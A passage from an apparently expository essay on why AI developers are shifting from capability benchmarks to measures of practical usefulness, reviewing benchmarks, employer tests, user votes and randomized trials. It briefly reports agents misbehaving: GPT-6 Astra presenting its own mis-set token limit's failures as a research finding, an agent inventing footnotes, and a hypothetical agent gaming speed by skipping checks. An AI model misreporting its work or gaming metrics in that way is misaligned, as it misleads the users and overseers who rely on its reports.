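Developers mostly say they look at usefulness because customers want finished work. Observers add that the leading models' scores on the old tests became too close to tell the models apart, and that high scores had not brought the economic effects many people expected. Some suspect that the interest in usefulness is marketing. So far, developers have kept their capability tests and added claims about usefulness.

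### Tests that no longer separate the leading models

Developers need tests on which better models score noticeably higher. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, used to be such a test. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 49% on it, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI listed scores for six models from three companies, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

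GPQA lasted about two years before models saturated it, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. ARC-AGI-3 may not last as long. Leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, "ARC-AGI-3", March 2026). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, but only 66% with the standard one (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

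Saturation explains why developers need new tests, but not why those tests should measure practical usefulness, since developers could write harder exams instead. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic reasoning test as text-only, short, easy to grade and still easier for human experts than for AI. It argues that designers can make room for progress by giving up any one of these features. Its examples include matching furniture parts to the steps of an IKEA manual, on which top models scored about 40%, and solving mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve. These two tests don't measure whether an agent saves people time.

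Some tests of valuable work are also partly meant to be hard. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its benchmark GDPx around fields where it expects the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say the benchmark's most notable feature is its difficulty. The best model scored 12% on release day, which leaves plenty of room to tell future models apart.

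### High scores and muted economic effects

By early 2026, models had matched professionals on OpenAI's GDPval, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) found the economic effects still muted. It also tested AI systems on three tasks from its author's job. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and the newsletter service Substack, about two hours of mostly tedious work. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy the text and ended up reading it screenshot by screenshot. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

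One person's three tasks are weak evidence, and agents have improved since, but the gap had not closed by November. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

Economic effects could be small even if the tests were good, because companies may need years to reorganize their work around a new technology, and agents can't do much of the work in the economy. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites an estimate that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. An agent with perfect scores on every computer-use benchmark could still leave most of the other 65% unchanged.

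### Yao's argument about how tests are run

In *The Second Half* (April 2025), Shunyu Yao, an OpenAI researcher at the time who had helped create WebShop and τ-bench, blamed the tests. Yao divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers invented methods and used benchmarks to show that they worked. Methods were harder to invent than benchmarks and more widely useful, so they got most of the credit. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark had about 1,300.

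In Yao's account, the first half ended when researchers found a recipe that works for many kinds of tasks. Years earlier, OpenAI had tried to turn the internet and the computer into training environments for agents, with projects such as World of Bits. The agents learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), but they never came close to mastering computer use, and skills from one domain did not carry over to another. They lacked the general knowledge that language models later learned from huge amounts of text. Once models had this knowledge and could reason in words before acting, reinforcement learning began to work far more broadly.

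The recipe makes the old way of doing research less rewarding. A new method for one task might improve results by 5%, Yao writes, while the next general model improves them by 30% without aiming at that task. If researchers create a harder benchmark, the recipe soon solves that too. AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on the bar exam, yet economic output had hardly changed. Yao calls this "the utility problem" and suspects it exists simply because tests differ from real work in basic ways that researchers take for granted.

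The first of Yao's two examples is that an agent in a standard test works alone. It receives an instruction, carries it out and gets a grade. Real customers don't send customer service one long message and wait ten minutes for a reply that settles everything. If the customer in the order-1042 task had two offices, a human assistant would ask which one the customer meant.

The second is that standard tests treat tasks as independent. A tester runs each of *n* tasks from a fresh start and averages the results *s₁* to *sₙ*:

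score = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*) ÷ *n*

When a benchmark resets everything between tasks, their order makes no difference because the agent carries nothing over from one to the next. Order matters a great deal at work, where people learn as they go. An engineer at Google gets better at fixing problems in the company's code as it becomes familiar, whereas an agent starts with no memory of the code every time. A benchmark that resets everything can't reward an agent for learning, so it gives researchers little reason to develop long-term memory.

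These assumptions did little harm while models were weak, because more intelligent models were usually more useful. Yao now wants researchers to design tests around real-world usefulness, solve them with the recipe, and invent new methods where the recipe fails.

Some benchmarks, including τ-bench and OSWorld 2.0, relax the first assumption by simulating users. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three prominent benchmarks of paid work, including GDPval, and found that each gave the AI one fixed instruction and graded one set of results.

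The second assumption is also still common. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes one exception, a benchmark where models play the same long board game repeatedly. The models play fairly well from the start but have improved little or not at all with practice. An average over independent tasks would hide this weakness, but someone who used the same agent every day would probably notice it.

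Yao's essay is more convincing as a criticism of tests than as an explanation of economic statistics. It doesn't estimate how much of the utility problem comes from these two assumptions. High prices, slow adoption or justified mistrust could matter just as much.

### Epoch AI's argument about which tasks designers chose

Epoch AI's 2025 essay on why benchmarks had not reflected economic impacts puts more emphasis on the tasks themselves. Researchers who worked on language models in 2016 tended not to think the models could do economically useful work, so they may have deliberately chosen simple tasks as stand-ins for real ones. AI then progressed faster than they expected, and the benchmarks were soon obsolete.

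Testing models on simpler tasks as stand-ins for real work was sensible at the time. If researchers had asked the models of 2016 to file an expense claim, every model would have scored zero, and nobody would have learned which was better. People later made the mistake of treating high scores on the stand-ins as forecasts of AI's effect on the economy.

The two essays suggest different changes to benchmarks. If Yao is right, a benchmark could keep its short tasks and add a user who answers questions and a memory that lasts. If Epoch AI is right, it needs tasks closer to real work, like the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0. Either change makes grading harder. Epoch AI noted in its 2026 essay on automating jobs that designers want tests that run quickly and automatically, which pushes them toward "clean" tasks with a definite end.

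### Customers, subscriptions and stated motives

When OpenAI launched Astra, its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that computer use was now "bringing real value to people every day", as Forlini reports. On its launch page, OpenAI promises documents and slides that need less work before people can use them, and quotes business customers such as the trading firm Jane Street, which found that Astra's code took fewer rounds of revision. Customers who pay for a report or a program want to know how much work will be left, which exam scores don't predict well.

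Agents have also become mass-market products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half ("Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy", CNA, October 2026). In December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects ("OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", December 2026).

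The number of accounts doesn't show how much work people hand over to AI. In Epoch AI's polling, people who used AI at work still mostly used it for part of a task. Epoch AI guesses in its August essay that fast and reliable computer use would lead many more people to use agents. If so, developers have a commercial reason to measure speed and reliability.

A flat monthly price probably gives developers another reason to look beyond capability tests. In June, one OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $26 with GPT-5.5, more than the $20 monthly subscription to Dots. Most errands are much shorter, and OpenAI's own costs may be well below its prices, but the company still keeps more of the $20 if its agent needs less computing. This motive is an inference from the prices, and OpenAI doesn't mention it in the Astra announcement.

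Saturation is another motive that observers attribute to developers. OpenAI presents its near-perfect scores as achievements, not as a reason for reporting minutes per task. Complaints about saturated tests often come from people who build tests, such as Kan and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis, which gave up on its office benchmark because the leading models were too good. Yao worked for a developer, but a personal essay is weak evidence of company policy.

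### Launch pages from 2024 to 2026

If developers now care more about usefulness, their launch announcements should have changed. OpenAI's pages for GPT-4o, from 2024, and Astra, from 2026, are two examples of these announcements. For 2025, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in theirs.

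| Launch material | Knowledge, mathematics and reasoning | Agents and work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Five of the six main text tests (the sixth covers short programs) | None of the six |
| 139 releases in 2025 | The most popular subjects, with a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, in first place | Increasingly common, with a test of repairing real software in seventh place |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The first results on the page | Ten of 40 rows of scores are under "Computer Use" and "Professional" |

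Work tasks have become more prominent. They fill the first two tables on the Astra page, ahead of coding, science and mathematics. OpenAI also reports that Astra and an updated harness together finish tasks from Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as its previous product. OpenAI was already advertising speed and price in 2024, when it described GPT-4o as twice as fast as its predecessor and half the price. Speed then meant how fast a model produced text, but now it can also mean how long an agent takes to finish a job.

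Developers still report capability tests, however. The Astra page opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 before turning to computer use. Developers tend to stop routinely reporting older tests, though this can take a long time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that models released after 2024 often lack scores on tests such as HellaSwag. But MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, or a variant of it, still appears in at least eight of the 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026 listed in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). MMLU does not appear on the Astra page.

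Developers promote practical usefulness more than they measure it. The rows about professional work also show capability tests, because none of them subtracts the time a user spends briefing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work. OpenAI's minutes-per-task figures for OSWorld 2.0 come closer to measuring usefulness, but they are from simulations and cover only the agent's time.

Two companies' launch pages might give a different picture. OpenAI had a particular reason to emphasize computer use, which it considered an important part of what was new in Astra. The choice of tests also affects which model appears to be ahead. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional tests, but trailed it by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

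### The case for keeping capability tests

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with benchmarks, acknowledges that developers can run capability tests regularly while they are still building a model. Usefulness takes much longer to measure. At 109 minutes per review, an expert would need about 400 hours to check one model's work on GDPval's 220 public tasks, which is too long for a team that wants to compare this week's version of a model with last week's.

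Capability tests can also reveal abilities that no product offers. OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards on 20 recent, serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 39.0% and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The version sold to the public refuses to write such attacks, so a study of how much time Astra saves its users would not detect this ability, which matters greatly to people who defend computer networks.

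Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, says that thorough capability tests can cost millions of dollars a year but argues that they give people time to prepare. The cost of reaching a given score has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. At those rates, performance that costs $9,000 today would cost between $10 and $1,000 a year from now, and far more people could afford to use or misuse it.

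Capability scores are also easier to compare over time than measures of usefulness. The time an agent saves depends on the user's skill and the product's features as well as on the model, and all of these change. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to detect whether progress is speeding up. This works because models that do well in one field tend to do well in others. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* cautions that although scores are good for ranking models roughly and recording milestones, their units are arbitrary. A rise from 40% to 60% may represent much more or much less progress than a rise from 60% to 80%.

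Capability tests also help explain failures. If an agent files a wrong expense claim, it may have misread a receipt or misunderstood a rule, and the developer needs to know which. Epoch AI defends reasoning tests for this reason, since an agent that fails at a long job may have failed to reason through a problem along the way.

### Usefulness as marketing

Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks in launch announcements increasingly serve as marketing. In their data, 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. Their descriptions of the same test also varied. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

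These findings are about benchmarks in general, but claims of usefulness are often even harder to check. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's internal tests of design and data-science work. OpenAI also chose which customers to quote, and its demonstration videos are edited excerpts. The claims may still be true, but a company is unlikely to publish a quote from a customer who found its agent unhelpful.

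Using human judges doesn't prevent developers from selecting their best results either. One of Yao's examples of a better test is Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. According to the blog post *State of Benchmarks*, Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model there before the public announcement. The highest score among so many variants is probably due partly to luck, as with the best of several runs.

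Developers can also train models for tests of usefulness, just as they can for exams. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people compete to improve it.

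The law is less of a concern when the practice closely resembles the job, because a model trained on Excel is more useful to an accountant. The problem arises when a score can improve without benefiting the user. For example, a developer could reduce an agent's minutes per task by having it skip the final check of its work, which the user would then have to do.

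## How is practical usefulness measured?

To measure how much an agent helps its user, researchers need tasks that people have to do in real life and an estimate of how the work would have gone without the agent. Benchmarks of simulated professional work are easy to repeat but leave out much of what happens in a workplace. Experiments with people at work come closest to real use, but they are slow, and the models tested are often out of date when the results appear.

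### Simulated professional work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its designers used O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each job, to cover most of the activities in those occupations. Industry experts based the tasks on real pieces of work, and reviewers checked them in several rounds. A model may have to handle design files, photos or video as well as documents.

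Experts then compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same task and choose the better one, without knowing who made which. They can judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a sales presentation is convincing. By early 2026, the best models had matched the professionals in these comparisons.

A blind comparison measures how often experts prefer a model's work to a professional's, but not how bad the model's work is when they don't. Suppose experts prefer the model's financial reports 55% of the time. If the other 45% are only a little clumsy, a company could use the model right away. If one report in ten contains an invented figure, the score may be the same, but somebody has to check every report.

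Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average. The automation rate is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

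When the benchmark came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but 38 projects out of 240 is 15.8%, and no whole number of projects gives 16.1%.) The newer models also used a stronger harness, so better models may explain only part of the increase. All three models now have successors, which probably do better.

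The automation rate counts all projects equally, whatever their price. If the 38 projects that Fable 5 completed were small jobs worth $200 each, it automated 15.8% of the projects but only about 5% of their total value. Work that a client could repair in ten minutes also counts as a failure. In the original tests, 45.6% of the failures fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A professional might have been able to use parts of that work.

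Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wide range of professional tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that in July, agents could complete only about one in four of them. By the break-even rule, an agent with that success rate can already save time on long tasks whose results are quick to check.

### Which work should count?

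These results range from parity with professionals to success on one project in six, and they depend a lot on which work the designers chose. None of them is therefore a general estimate of how much professional work agents can do.

GDPx covers only fields where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to matter most. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for selecting fields by their share of GDP or from the O*NET list, because AI's effects are very uneven across the economy. They argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. They therefore chose 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and left out industries such as government and real estate. Fourteen specialist partners helped them produce 206 tasks.

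| Benchmark | Work | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | An expert prefers the model's work to a professional's | Parity with professionals by early 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The work is at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks from many fields | The agent completes the task | About 25% in July 2026 |
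| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | All-or-nothing grading in law and finance, with partial credit possible elsewhere | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Kan and colleagues' choice is sensible for comparing the most expensive models. The customer in the order-1042 task needs an address changed, and a cheap model may do that just as well as one that can design a chip. Models would soon saturate a benchmark full of such errands, which would then show very little about what a more expensive model adds.

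The same choice is a poor basis for estimating how useful AI is to people in general. Let *wⱼ* be field *j*'s share of all work, and *sⱼ* the share of working time that AI saves in that field. Then

total saving = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + … + *wₙsₙ*

Suppose AI saves 30% of the time in advanced fields that make up 5% of all work, and 2% of the time everywhere else. The advanced fields then contribute 1.5 percentage points to the total time saved, and the rest of the economy contributes 1.9. A benchmark limited to the advanced fields would miss more than half of the savings. Its designers would also have to guess where AI will matter most. Weighting fields by their share of GDP avoids that guess, because the shares are public figures that designers can't adjust to suit their expectations. However, a field can have a large share of GDP even if AI can do little of its work.

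OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx in late November with 19.3%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other company, scored 10.9%. Kan and colleagues call OpenAI the "current king of GDPx", but chance could easily explain its 2.9-point lead over Anthropic. The standard error of that lead is up to about 3.8 points if every task counts equally and the runs are independent. OpenAI's lead over Google is more convincing.

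Safety filters lowered some of these scores because they sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend). Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible, since a refusal limits what a user can do but is a poor measure of intelligence. A measure of practical usefulness should clearly count refusals, because a biologist gets no help from a model that refuses the request.

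### An employer's own tasks

An employer can test agents on realistic tasks by using its own work. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with 11 tasks and six models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

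In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. They say a score of 100% would mean that the organization could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

This doesn't mean the models could do two thirds of the job, because they may have met mostly the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. The leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

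Two of the failures differ in how easily a user could catch them. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into the chart that it no longer communicated well. An editor would notice this immediately. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. To catch that mistake, someone would have to check the individual runs, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

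Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index fell short when Epoch repeated the work test in November. Capability and usefulness may still be related, since GPT-6 Astra led both the index and the work test in October.

Eleven tasks at one small research organization are also a narrow sample. An agent that could meet the standard on one such task in ten would fail all 11 about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). The standard is strict, because employers often ask people to revise a first draft too. Giving a new employee the same 11 tasks, with one attempt at each and no questions allowed, would show how much of the shortfall comes from those conditions.

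Another reason to be careful with later results from this test is that they could understate agents' progress. Epoch AI removed a task in which the model makes a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. The organization now partly automates this step in its daily work. That is better evidence of usefulness than any score in the study, since an employer changed how it works. But if Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks that agents can do, only those they can't do will remain. The average score could then stay flat for years while agents take over more of the work. A running count of the removed tasks would show this progress.

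### Votes by users

In Computer Agent Arena, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a user enters a task of their choice, two agents attempt it, and the user judges which did better. The agents are anonymous, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote.

A common way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a rating θ so that

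chance that users prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

The ranking uses the ratings that best fit all the votes, even if users never compared some pairs of agents directly. If agent A's rating is 0.5 higher than agent B's, users are expected to prefer A about 62% of the time.

The Arena's ranking differs from OSWorld's, probably partly because users' requests tend to be different from benchmark tasks and less precise. Users can also value things that a final-state check doesn't measure, such as a clear explanation of what the agent did. The disagreement is a good reason not to choose an agent by its OSWorld score alone, but it doesn't show that the users were right, because they can only judge what they notice.

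Suppose two agents attempt the order-1042 task. The first changes the address, checks the other two orders and reports what it did in a dry sentence. The second is faster and friendlier, but it also redirects order 1043. A user who looks only at order 1042 will probably vote for the second agent. Voters can miss a leaked password or a wrong figure in a long spreadsheet for the same reason. They also usually don't pay for the run or depend on its result, so they have little reason to spend fifteen minutes checking it.

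Votes also measure only which agent is better. If both agents fail, the one that fails more gracefully can keep winning votes without being worth using. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether each agent completed the task.

In November, many people on Twitter praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon and complained about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Neon was only sixth on GDPx, the benchmark made by Kan and colleagues. They agree that OpenAI's new models are unpleasant to work with, but defend their ranking because they think most of the people posting don't give the models hard enough problems to notice the difference in intelligence. A benchmark's makers have an obvious interest in explaining away such disagreement. Some of what makes an agent pleasant also makes it useful, because an agent that understands a short request takes less time to brief.

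### Records of actual use

Companies can record how often agents succeed at work that people delegate to them. People whose own work depends on the result have more reason to choose tasks carefully and check what the agent did. OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These separate figures are more helpful than the average for deciding what to delegate.

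Success rates on delegated tasks can overstate an agent's usefulness because people tend to delegate what they expect to work. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks and gives an agent the 50 that look most suitable. The agent completes 23 of them, a success rate of 46%. If it would have completed only 5 of the other 50, its success rate on all 100 tasks would be 28%.

Selection also makes it hard to measure progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay the same even though the agents do far more. Or researchers may learn which tasks the agents are good at and assign more of those, so the rate could rise even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI reduces this problem by comparing tasks of similar length, but two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Although the record alone can't prove it,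 the doubling since March probably reflects mostly better agents, because models improved on many other tests in the same months.

Developers also select the tasks they give agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents for real use, found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. A typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes hundreds of tool calls. Deployed agents may therefore look reliable partly because their developers give them short tasks and keep a person available to intervene. The survey is a year old, and many companies have probably let their agents work longer without intervention since then.

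A count of tasks that an agent completed alone would also leave out the savings of people who use AI for only part of a task, which is the usual pattern in Epoch AI's polling.

Some companies count output instead. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that eight times as much code is not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. In one common economic model, output grows by a factor of

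*c^a*

where *c* is the growth in code and *a* is the share of working time that goes into coding. If coding takes half of the time, eight times the code means 2.8 times the research (8^0.5). If it takes a third, the factor is 2.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, since a model can easily write fifty lines where a person would write ten. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Infobae reported in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026) that by the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. The two figures may use slightly different baselines. Still, research output is very unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, so the amount of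 code is a poor measure of useful work.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work further downstream. They had records of 300 million events from 718 firms, including code changes, entries in task-tracking software and calendar meetings. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted them with how it changed over the same period at firms that had not:

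effect = (after − before at adopting firms) − (after − before at other firms)

The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Extra work for a colleague may therefore offset some of the time an agent saves its user, and measuring only the user's hours would leave that work out.

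Comparing changes removes any lasting differences between firms, such as size, but it doesn't rule out that firms adopt AI when their output is about to change anyway, for example because they have just hired a new head of engineering.

### Randomized trials

To measure the effect of access to AI, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it. Let *T₁* be the time a task takes with AI and *T₀* the time it takes without AI. Nobody can observe both for the same person doing the same task for the first time. If researchers simply compare tasks that people did with AI and tasks they did without it, they get

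E[*T₁* | AI] − E[*T₀* | no AI] = E[*T₁* − *T₀* | AI] + ( E[*T₀* | AI] − E[*T₀* | no AI] )

E stands for the average. The first term on the right is the effect of AI on the tasks where people used it, and the term in parentheses is the error from selection. If people use AI for half-hour tasks and do two-hour tasks themselves, the tasks done with AI will take 90 minutes less than the others even if AI saves no time.

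A randomized trial assigns access to AI at random, either by person or by task. The tasks done with and without access are then equally hard on average, so the selection term disappears. The other methods must assume that term is small or estimate it, so only a randomized trial measures the effect of access directly.

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Surveys in which people estimate their own time savings are therefore weak evidence, even when those people are experts at the job.

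The result became famous, and many people read too much into it. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools are not useful in general, even though METR had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Experienced developers working on familiar code have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do, and the AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

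### Why trials age quickly

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new participants, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have had no effect.

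The larger problem was selection bias, which had returned before randomization. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR adds in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that developers kept some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up. The people and tasks that AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing.

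For example, suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 from the trial, AI helps with only 10 of the remaining 70 tasks, and even a perfectly run trial would find a saving of about 7%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this pattern in the tasks that remained. AI reduced working time by an estimated 6% across the whole sample and by an estimated 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers' predictions thus seem to have been somewhat informative, and the tasks they withheld might have shown even larger savings.

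Becker and colleagues describe two further difficulties. They had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have attracted different developers. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so it was no longer clear how long a task took. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, each task took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's time. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but consider their data very weak evidence of how much more.

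A trial's findings go out of date quickly because recruiting people, collecting months of their work and analyzing it takes longer than a model remains the best available. People also get better at using the tools, so an old trial underestimates what current models and users can do. And as AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes it harder to form a fair comparison group.

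METR's newest design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the last of these difficulties by giving every participant AI. The study randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

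Nobody in the trial could hold back a suitable task or refuse to work without AI, and a study of a single task is quick enough to repeat when a new model comes out. But the trial measures what a better model adds for people who already have AI, not the effect of having AI at all. METR also describes the study as a pilot. The task has a clear numerical goal, and agents did best on clearly defined work in Epoch AI's test, so the speed-up might well be smaller for someone who has to decide what is worth researching.

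## How does making a product more useful differ from making a model more intelligent?

METR's participants worked about 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6, so the better model helped them. A developer could also have made the older model more useful by speeding up its replies, making its results easier to check or lowering its price.

A model becomes more intelligent when it can solve a wider range of new problems under the same conditions. A product becomes more useful when people get more benefit from each task they delegate, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier formula for time saved, a more intelligent model mainly raises *p*, the chance of success, including on tasks that no agent could do before. Product work can also raise *p*, but much of it shortens briefing, checking and waiting, lowers the price, or helps the user catch failures.

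Suppose an agent already completes the order-1042 task 98% of the time, and the customer spends a minute checking all three orders each time. When the agent fails, changing the address by hand takes another minute, so a perfect model would save the customer only 1.2 seconds per task on average. A screen that shows the old and new address of every changed order, with an "Undo" button, might cut the check to ten seconds and save 50 seconds per task.

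### What a developer can change around the model

Tools and connections determine what the agent can reach and how quickly it can work. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) gives the example of renaming 100 photos, which an agent can do with one short script or about a hundred rounds of clicking and typing. A connection to an account can matter even more. For a customer who wants to change order 1042, an ordinary agent that can log in to the shop is more useful than a brilliant one that can't.

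Memory lets users give an agent shorter instructions and helps the agent with long jobs. In OpenAI's Codex, older models summarized their work whenever their input filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session. A shopping agent could also remember which address the customer means by "the office".

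A product's permissions and interface determine what the agent may do without asking and how the user supervises it. A chatbot's user can ask for another answer, but someone using an agent to book flights needs a way to step in before a costly mistake, without constant interruptions.

Developers can also sell the same model at different speeds. OpenAI offers Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price. If a run normally takes 40 minutes and costs $15, doubling the speed saves 20 minutes for an extra $15. That is worth it for someone who would otherwise sit and wait and whose time is worth $1 a minute, but someone who does other work in the meantime loses $15. A price cut, by contrast, makes the product more useful to every paying customer without changing any benchmark score.

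### Training on particular workflows

Training a model on particular workflows makes it harder to separate a more useful product from a more intelligent model. OpenAI gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which changed the model itself, but the purpose was to make a product better at known kinds of work.

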